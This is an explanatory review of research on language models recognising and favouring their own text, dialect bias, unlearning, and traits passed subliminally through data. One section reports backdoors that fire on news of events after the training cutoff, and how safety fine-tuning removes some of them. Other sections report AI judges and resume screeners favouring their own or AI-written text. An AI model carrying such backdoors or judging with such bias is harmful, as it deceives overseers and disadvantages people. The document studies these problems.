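St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trace much of the disagreement to the format of the tests. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models were generally better at picking their own text from a pair than at judging whether a single text was theirs, and their performance also varied with the kind of text.

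A model shown two texts can also pick the better one and call it its own. St. Amand and colleagues asked models which text in each pair they had written and, separately, which was better. Models that correctly identified their own text more often also chose it as better more often. The two measures were strongly related, with an R² (the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for) of 0.61 to 0.89, depending on the kind of text. When the models saw one text at a time, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75.

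Models attributed the better text to themselves, so a strong model can appear to recognize itself when its rival is weak. Against stronger rivals, models fell below chance. Quality does not explain all of the results, because 21 of 23 model configurations still scored above chance in the main side-by-side test when the researchers estimated accuracy against a rival of equal strength. The difference from chance was statistically clear for only 17 of them.

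The same study provides evidence that recognition can cause self-preference. The researchers trained three open models to identify their own text, then had each model rank its own answers to 805 instructions alongside other models' answers. In the training format closest to the ranking task, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by an average of 0.76 places and Qwen 3.0 30B by 0.45. But Llama 3.1 8B moved its own answers down in five of seven training conditions.

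After being trained to claim Qwen's text as its own, GPT-OSS 20B moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places. Qwen, trained to claim the text of a larger GPT-OSS model, moved that model's answers up by 0.33. The judges' preferences followed the false claim of authorship, which would not have happened if training had only made them more sensitive to style. Training can therefore strengthen self-preference and redirect it. These results do not show whether weakening recognition removes the preference.

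### Recognition without a correct answer

A model's activations can distinguish its own text even when its answers do not. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had small models summarize BBC news articles in one or two sentences, then trained a linear probe on the models' activations to tell these summaries from the BBC's own. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.99 even when the model received only the summary. In the same setting, a simpler test based on how predictable the text was to the model scored 0.48, no better than guessing.

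The probe only had to separate a model's text from human text, so it may have detected AI writing in general. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also compared models with one another. Qwen3-8B was right 39% of the time on average when asked whether it had written a text. Classifying its activations and using the result to steer its answer raised this to 83%. With this steering, accuracy was 99.5% when the other texts were by people, but only 66% when they were by a Llama model. The activations distinguish AI writing from human writing much better than they distinguish one model's writing from a similar model's.

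Recognizing its own text may also affect a model's behavior when it isn't asked who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how confident models were about the next token while reading different texts. Each of five chat models was more confident when reading its own answers than when reading the other four models' answers to the same questions. A version of Llama trained only to predict text showed no such gap. The effect was absent in chat models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

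The researchers also found that models could report when someone else had written the start of their answer, but that this ability used a different internal mechanism from the change in certainty. Training a model to stop identifying its own text might therefore leave the mechanism behind the change in certainty intact.

### Preference for all AI writing

A model judge that prefers its own answer to a person's may prefer AI prose in general, not its own in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated the two preferences using data from a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues. In that study, five models chose between human and AI descriptions of products, research papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

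Żatuchin found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval: −0.8 to 4.6), after accounting for how much the judges as a group liked each model's writing and how much each judge liked AI writing overall. A five-point difference would very probably have shown up in the data. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares an interest in the result. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

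Other studies find that self-preference varies. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that two separate models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. According to Żatuchin's survey of the research, eight of the 20 judges favored their own answers and nine favored their rivals'. Żatuchin also writes that in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), only about half of the previously reported cases of self-preference passed a stricter statistical test.

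Simply telling a recent model who wrote something may have little effect on how it judges it. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed earlier judgments that the researchers described either as its own or as someone else's. The description changed its accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. Żatuchin cites another study, by Chae and colleagues, in which a "self" label did change judges' scores.

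These distinctions affect which pairs a developer should train on. Training on human and AI versions of the same answer can teach a grader to ignore the difference between the two, but the grader might still favor its own prose over another model's. To remove that preference, the developer would need to train on the same answer written in the styles of several models.

### Disguising the author

Researchers have also tried to make the judge's own text harder to recognize, without retraining the judge. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about long passages, which have known right answers. It focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the competing answer was right. In these cases, judges that preferred their own answer also tended to identify it as theirs (a correlation of 0.63).

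The researchers then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges recognized their own answers less often and chose the correct rival more often, but the improvement was modest. Kimi K2's accuracy in these cases rose from 28.8% to 32.2%, and Mistral Small's from 26.8% to 33.5%. Human raters found no difference in quality after the changes, and the same changes had much less effect on judges that had not written the answers, which suggests that the improvement did not come from making the answers worse.

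A little disguise reduces self-preference, but Mahbub and Feng found that removing all differences in style increased it. They had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judge could still tell the answers apart by their claims, and it chose the one it agreed with.

Part of the remaining preference was therefore not a reaction to authorship. A judge that misunderstands a passage tends to prefer the wrong answer whoever wrote it, and the remedy is to make the judge better at answering the question. A further test showed that style also mattered. When the researchers attached the judge's explanation to the rival's correct answer, and the rival's explanation to the judge's wrong one, the three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct answer.

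Even a successful disguise can make a judge less accurate. Across all questions on which exactly one answer was right, replacing two words improved accuracy for six of nine judges but lowered DeepSeek-V3's by 2.8 points. Some of a judge's preference for its own answers is justified, because they are often correct.

### Instructions and voting in hiring

The effect can be large in hiring, where an applicant may write a resume with the same model the employer uses to screen it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 resumes people had written before AI writing tools became common. Models wrote a new opening summary for each resume, based on the rest of its text. Each model then chose between its own summary and the applicant's.

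The researchers measured bias as the chance that a model picked its own summary minus the chance that it picked the person's, after adjusting for features such as length, tone and sentence structure. GPT-4o's bias of 82 points means it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and the person's 9%. They tried two separate remedies, an instruction not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the resume, and a majority vote among the model and two small Llama models that showed little self-preference.

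| Model | Bias before | With the instruction | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 points | 61 points | 30 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 points | 30 points | 23 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 points | 60 points | 29 points |

Even with the instruction, GPT-4o would choose its own summary about 80% of the time. Voting helped more, but it works by letting the small models outvote the large one. If the small models are poor judges of resumes, voting will also weaken a justified preference for the better summary.

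Much of this bias may be a general preference for AI writing. When models compared their own summaries with other models', their preference for their own was weaker and less consistent, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. But either bias puts people who write their own resumes at a disadvantage. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own summaries.

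Yang and colleagues also reduced self-preference, by 31.5% on average, by having judges compare answers on several separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict. Like the disguise, the instruction and the vote, this method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the reaction can return when a developer uses the model differently.

### Dialect and open mentions of race

Training can also remove a model's reaction to one sign of a property while leaving its reaction to another. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, compared how models described people when the prompt openly mentioned African Americans and when it contained only something the person had said, in either African American English or Standardized American English. One pair of statements began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so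 happy when I wake up".

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both trained on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The adjectives these models most strongly associated with African Americans were all positive when the prompt mentioned race, but all negative when the prompt used African American English without mentioning race. Across the 12 models tested, speakers of African American English were matched with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, the models also chose the death penalty more often for defendants who spoke the dialect.

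A likely reason is that raters can easily spot an offensive statement about a group, but they rarely see the same message in two dialects, so they cannot notice that the model treats them differently. The feedback may also be biased. Developers often replace human raters with a reward model trained to predict their ratings. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models favor replies in mainstream white English even when the user writes in African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites an average 4% drop in reward models' accuracy on texts closer to African American English.

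Later studies confirm the reaction to dialect but complicate the finding about open bias. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same method and found that every model had unfavorable associations with African Americans even when the prompt mentioned race. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three newer models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models rated the African American English versions less favorably, and naming the dialect made the difference larger. Hofmann and colleagues had mentioned race rather than the dialect, so the two tests of open bias are not quite the same.

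Kondapally and colleagues also trained models directly for equal treatment, using the score a model gave the standard version of a tweet as the target for both versions. This reduced the bias on some traits when the model rated one tweet at a time. The bias had been larger when the model compared the two versions side by side, and there the improvement was inconsistent across traits. The training may have carried over poorly to comparisons because the target scores came from tweets rated alone.

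Good pairs are also hard to make. The tweets were originally in African American English, and people wrote the standard versions. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the method to Nigerian varieties of English. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions of 260 sentences, and two native speakers checked them. According to the paper, such sentences reflect the model's version of the dialect. Training on them might not remove a reaction to features that speakers use but the model does not reproduce.

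### News from after the training data

Sometimes ordinary training removes a reaction without any matched pairs. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines about events after their training data ended. Nothing in a headline shows that the event came after the training data, so the model has to infer this from what it knows. Probes of the models' activations distinguished past from future events with 90% accuracy.

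The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. This largely removed the behavior tied to later events, but worked poorly on behavior tied to a fixed phrase. The difference may arise because a model recognizes later events through many features of ordinary text, so ordinary training changes its reaction to them. A rare phrase does not appear in that training, so the reaction to it can survive.

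The difference was smaller for the larger of the two models, and both were small by current standards. A more capable model may recognize later events more precisely, and its reaction may then be as easy to isolate from ordinary text as a reaction to a fixed phrase. The researchers also planted the behavior themselves, and a preference that a model acquires from large amounts of ordinary text, such as one for AI prose, may be harder to remove.

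### Removing a cue or the whole reaction

Gupta and colleagues tested how far the effects of consistency training (training for equal treatment) spread. During training, they placed a hint before each question, and about 80% of these hints named a wrong answer. They then measured how much misleading hints influenced two models when placed there or elsewhere in the prompt. All four versions of the training greatly reduced this influence when the hint came before the question. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, two of the versions removed less than a tenth of its influence on either model. The training also worked less well on kinds of hints it had not included.

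The researchers then examined the mechanism that carries the hint to the answer, a small set of attention heads (components that move information between parts of the prompt). In the trained models, they replaced these heads' activity with their activity on the same question without a hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads corrected at most 12%. Training had therefore left this mechanism in place. For two of the methods, training made most of its changes in earlier layers, which suggests that the hint affected the mechanism less when it appeared in the same position as in training.

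An essay grader could fail in the same way. If the university has one AI rewrite all the training essays, the grader may learn to ignore phrases that AI often uses but still give higher marks to essays with another AI's phrases. Using several AI systems and several ways of presenting the essays would make such shortcuts less useful. The university should then test the grader on an AI system and a format left out of training, because the grader could give equal marks within the training pairs just by ignoring the cues in those pairs.

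A test of such training should also check that the grader still distinguishes good essays from bad ones. One of Gupta and colleagues' methods appeared to make Gemma resist hints wherever they were placed, but the model had come to favor D, which it chose on 54% of questions without a hint. A model that usually answers D will seem to resist any hint that names another letter. Under a stricter count that allowed for this habit, the method removed only 18% of the influence of hints placed just after the answer options.

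## Whether removing data by its source removes the behavior

A developer who wants a model to forget certain documents also needs to know the hidden property, in this case the documents' source, only during training. If a publisher withdraws permission for a novel, the developer can look up which files came from that publisher and delete them, and the model never has to recognize the novel.

The trained model is harder to correct than the collection of files. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find and delete one document in a model's weights as they would an entry in a database. Training on the novel changed many weights slightly, and training on other documents changed the same weights.

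### Retraining and shards

The surest method is to delete the files and train a new model from scratch on the rest, because text that the new model never received cannot have influenced its weights. But retraining is expensive. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) report in *FlexOlmo* that training a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took 512 H100 graphics processors three days, or about 37,000 processor-hours. The leading models are much larger. A developer can save money by handling many deletion requests in one training run, but the data's owners then have to wait.

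Exact unlearning guarantees that removed data has no influence on the model, as full retraining does, but it requires less retraining. In a common version, the developer splits the training data into parts called shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, removing one document takes a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining.

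Sharding saves less retraining as removal requests accumulate. Twenty requests for documents scattered at random would affect, on average, 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 13, of the 20 shards. If the developer sorts the shards by source instead, a publisher can withdraw a thousand books and affect only one shard. Either way, each model learns from only a fraction of the data, which usually makes it weaker. Bogen and colleagues add that developers cannot apply such a design to a model they have already trained.

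Retraining and sharding remove only the files on the developer's list. If the date-conversion function is in both packages and the developer removes the GPL copy, the new model can still learn the function from the MIT copy. That is fine here because the company is allowed to reuse the MIT version, but it would be a problem if the developer removed a pirated novel and the records listed a second copy under another name. Membership inference is too unreliable to find such copies, so the developer would have to search the data for the novel's sentences.

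### Approximate unlearning

Developers can also adjust the weights of the finished model. They need a forget set, which contains the text to remove, and a retain set, which represents what the model should still be able to do. Training then minimizes a combined loss:

total loss = λ × forget loss + retain loss

A larger λ makes the model forget more, usually at a greater cost to its other abilities.

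*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) describes several choices for the forget and retain losses. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to lower the probability the model gives to the forget set, and has no retain loss. Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because a probability can always go lower, and the model may start to write nonsense. Negative preference optimization (NPO) avoids this by comparing the model with its original version. If r is the probability that the model now gives a text divided by the probability that the original gave it, the forget loss is:

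(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

Here β is a positive number the developer chooses. The pressure to forget weakens as r falls. With β = 1, the pressure drops to about 2% of its initial value once the text is a hundredth as probable as it was at the start.

Shkabrii and colleagues' method, PINT, changes the model's activations so that they carry as little information as possible about the next token in the forget set but stay close to their original values on the retain set. In a simplified example, the original model predicts all nine tokens of a statement about an invented author's parents. After PINT is applied, the model misses "florist", "game" and "developer" but still predicts the other six, which include words like "was" and "a" that it can predict without memorizing the statement.

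None of these methods offers the same guarantee as retraining. Researchers can test whether the data still influences the model by adding random noise to some examples before training. After unlearning, they check whether the model's gradients (the changes that further training would make to its weights) still correlate with that noise. PINT was the only method in the comparison that made the noise undetectable while keeping the model nearly as useful as before.

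### Influence and outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that people now use "unlearning" for two goals. Removal means that certain data has no influence on the model's weights, and suppression means that certain content does not appear in its outputs. Achieving one does not guarantee the other. Retraining and sharding achieve removal. Output filters aim at suppression, as do most unlearning methods for models that generate text or images.

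A filter that blocks passages from the novel leaves the novel's influence on the weights in place. The filter also needs information about the novel to recognize it, so the system as a whole still contains information about the book. Suppressing outputs does little for some complaints, such as a man's objection that a company trained on his medical records without his consent. Removal may not satisfy every complaint either, since Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that nothing done later cures an unlawful copy.

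Removing data by its source can leave a model's outputs much the same, because models generalize. The image model CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. These include no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but they include people's own photographs, some from places like Disney World, and the model can draw a recognizable Mickey. Retraining a speech model without the recordings of ten speakers barely changed how well it imitated their voices.

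The same thing would happen with the novel. Suppose the developer deletes it and retrains from scratch, but the training data still contains newspaper reviews, essays that quote the book, and a fan encyclopedia released under a Creative Commons license. The table shows what the new model could probably do.

| Request | Can the new model do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recite chapter 12 | No | Only the deleted file contained the chapter |
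| Complete the famous first sentence | Yes | Many reviews quote it |
| Summarize the plot | Yes | The fan encyclopedia tells it |
| Translate a chapter that the user pastes in | Yes | The chapter is in the request |

Removal by source worked perfectly here, but it stopped only the behavior that depended on the deleted file alone. Some of the remaining behavior is harmless, because copyright does not protect facts or ideas, and a short quotation in a review is often fair use. But if a user asked for a new chapter with the same characters, the model could write it from the encyclopedia, and that chapter might infringe the novelist's rights.

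The developer could also delete the reviews and the encyclopedia, although their authors allow the use, but would then have to decide where to stop. Bogen and colleagues point out that for Spider-Man, a thorough list of what to delete might include everything about comic books, spiders and the colors blue and red. A license determines which documents the developer should remove, but the model's abilities depend on what all the documents contain.

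The last row of the table matters most for selective removal. Even a model retrained without any GPL code cannot identify which package the employee's twenty lines came from.

### Results on books and authors

In 2023, Microsoft researchers released a version of Llama 2 that was supposed to have forgotten the Harry Potter novels. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that its answers still include details from the books, even when the questions never name the series. In one answer, the model correctly gave rules of Quidditch and used the term "Quaffle", but placed the sport in Terry Pratchett's *Discworld* books. In another, it named Beauxbatons, a school in the novels.

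Two benchmarks from 2024 made such tests more systematic. One of them, TOFU, has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data, so no reviews or fan pages can supply the answers after unlearning. According to *FAME* (2025), the original results showed that no method deleted the information completely without making the model worse. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) notes that the test reuses the questions from training, so a method might suppress the answers to those exact questions but leave the information available to anyone who asks differently. *OpenUnlearning* therefore adds paraphrased questions.

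The other benchmark, MUSE, uses real books and news articles. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) defines three of its measures:

- **Verbatim memorization:** how closely the model continues a passage when given the opening.
- **Knowledge memorization:** how well it answers questions about the text.
- **Privacy leakage:** how far the traces that membership inference looks for differ from those in a model retrained without the text.

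The ideal privacy score is near zero, and a method can score too high or too low. If unlearning makes the novel much less probable than a book the model was not trained on, that gap is a sign that someone tried to remove the novel.

According to *FAME*, most methods in the original MUSE tests reduced memorization only partly and considerably damaged what the model was supposed to keep. More recent methods do better. Shkabrii and colleagues found that PINT had the best average trade-off between forgetting and usefulness across eight tests, which covered books, news and invented authors, among other material, and used models of up to 7 billion parameters. They compared the methods at many strengths because the method that appears best can depend on the strength chosen for each.

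Unlearning can eliminate exact copying from the texts it targets. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), models fine-tuned on texts in two languages reproduced nearly all the test passages exactly. After unlearning with negative preference optimization (NPO), they reproduced none. Scores for similarity of style and content also fell sharply. According to the paper, counting matching words is of little use for judging whether an output is too close to a book in its characters, plot or invented world, which European copyright law can also protect.

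These results concern suppression, since a model that stops reciting a passage may still have it in its weights. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that later fine-tuning can restore the recall of copyrighted books that safety training had suppressed.

### Reserving part of the model

A developer who expects to remove some data later can keep its influence in one place from the start. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by controlling which weights each document can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe an improved version called selective gradient masking (SGTM):

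1. Reserve a small share of the model's weights for the data that may have to go.
2. When the model trains on a document labeled "forget", update only the reserved weights.
3. When it trains on a document labeled "retain", switch the reserved weights off, so that the model learns to work without them.
4. Train normally on documents without a reliable label.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

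The researchers first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its Spanish. To imitate mistakes in the records, they left some of the Spanish stories unlabeled. With 20% unlabeled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without its updates being confined to the reserved weights. After the removal, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% as many.

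Shilov and colleagues call this ratio leakage. It stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and was lower in larger models. If a developer instead deletes the labeled documents before training, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every Spanish document left unlabeled.

SGTM tolerates missing labels because the labeled Spanish stories train the reserved weights to handle Spanish. The model then uses those weights for unlabeled Spanish stories too, so these stories mostly update the same weights. This works only if the unlabeled documents resemble the labeled ones. A GPL function that has lost its label may look no more like the other GPL code than like the MIT code, so little would direct its influence to the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues tested removing a language and a subject, which are both visible in the text, but not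 a license. For licenses, leakage could be much closer to 1, except where a project's style makes its code recognizable.

SGTM also removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. It removed more than either of two filters, one that deleted biology articles and one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same performance on other subjects.

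The removal was also hard to reverse. The researchers fine-tuned each model on biology until it was as good at the subject as a model trained on everything. This took 92 million tokens after SGTM, the same as for the stricter filter, but only 13 million after RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles the activations for unwanted text. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions.

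### Modules that an owner can withdraw

FlexOlmo gives each owner's data its own part of the model, called an expert. Shi and colleagues first train a model on public data. Each owner then takes a copy, adds an expert, and trains it only on their own data while the public part stays fixed. Owners contribute only the finished expert, so they never have to share their documents. A router with a separate entry for each expert selects which experts process each token. If an owner withdraws their data, the developer deletes their expert and its router entry, without retraining the model.

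The researchers used 24 tasks to test a version with public data, mathematics, educational text and code. They compared it with a similar model trained on all the data together.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, without further tuning of the router | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, with further tuning | 47.8 |
| All data together, same training computation | 46.3 |
| All data together, twice the training computation | 51.5 |

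Keeping the sources apart therefore did not lower the score at equal computation, but FlexOlmo scored 3.7 points lower than the model trained on all the data with twice as much computation. In another test, a version of FlexOlmo with three experts needed 2.5 times as much computation to answer as an ordinary model, though it scored higher (52.8 against 49.8).

When the researchers removed the news expert from a larger version with eight experts, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. The news came from a web collection that a classifier had sorted by content, so any articles the classifier missed would have stayed in the public part. An owner who contributes files from its own archive would not have this problem, unless other websites had copied those files.

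The further tuning in the table slightly weakens the guarantee. A classifier trained on each owner's data picks similar public documents for this tuning. After an owner withdraws, the rest of the router may still reflect the documents picked using that owner's data. A developer who wants complete removal can repeat the tuning without those documents, or skip it and accept the lower score.

Withdrawal also removes a whole expert at a time. If a publisher contributes 5,000 novels and the author of one objects, the publisher has to either retrain the expert on the other 4,999 or withdraw all 5,000.

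FlexOlmo is useful when permissions depend on the user, because the developer can switch an expert off for one customer and leave it on for another. A company that sells closed-source software could use a coding model without the expert trained on GPL code, while a free-software project could keep that expert.

To measure how much text someone could extract, Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and sampled ten continuations of each. With the mathematics expert included, FlexOlmo closely reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary model trained on the same data. The public model, which had never trained on these documents, reproduced 0.1% of them, apparently because some openings allow only one sensible continuation. Deleting the expert would therefore not bring the rate to zero.

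### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the example of the novel, other documents that were visibly about the book preserved some of the behavior. Sometimes the documents that cause a behavior have no visible connection to it, so a developer cannot find them by reading.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass a preference to another model through data that doesn't mention it, which they named subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every output that referred to owls, then fine-tuned a student, a second copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers. The student then chose the owl as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

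Gisler and colleagues found the same effect with ordinary sentences. They had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase statements unrelated to animals, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. When the teacher was told to love dolphins, its students chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a teacher without such instructions. The difference was 11 points for eagles but under 4 for three other animals.

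The effect was about as strong when the sentences were hostile to the animal. Students of the dolphin-loving teacher liked dolphins 18 points more after training on faithful paraphrases of such sentences, including one that called dolphins "vicious bullies". A filter that removed praise of dolphins would have kept all of these sentences.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model, and it also depends on the fine-tuning method. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The number of added weights depends on a setting called the rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect peaked at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They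 concluded that it was a fragile product of LoRA.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and weakened steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time at the lowest rank, but 3% when all its weights were trained. Other common ways of restraining training and larger amounts of data also strengthened the effect. Training all the weights on a small set of examples therefore seems fairly safe, but developers cannot assume the same for a very large set.

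Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. A related effect, phantom transfer, happens more easily between different models. In phantom transfer, though, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and people or models that read the answers carefully can often find hints of the trait.

A developer who cannot see the trait in the data can still exclude the data by its source. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking provenance and testing the model that generated the data may work where reading the data fails, though they did not try it. The record would need to include more than the model's name, because in their experiments GPT-4.1 nano produced both the data that passed on a love of dolphins and the data that did not, and only its instructions differed.

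The record of where data came from would also have to go back further than the last model. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to prefer owls and trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers it generated. They then trained another fresh copy on that student's numbers, and so on for ten generations. Asked to choose an animal, the first generation of students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The researchers ran three such chains and chose two of the starting models because they produced plenty of usable numbers, so the rates may not be typical.

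Testing the model that generated the data can also miss the trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions that had accompanied training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but a probe still found the trait in its activations on every question. This generation was trained on numbers from a model that had also trained only on numbers. A developer would have to trace the data back through nine students to find the one model that had trained on text about owls.
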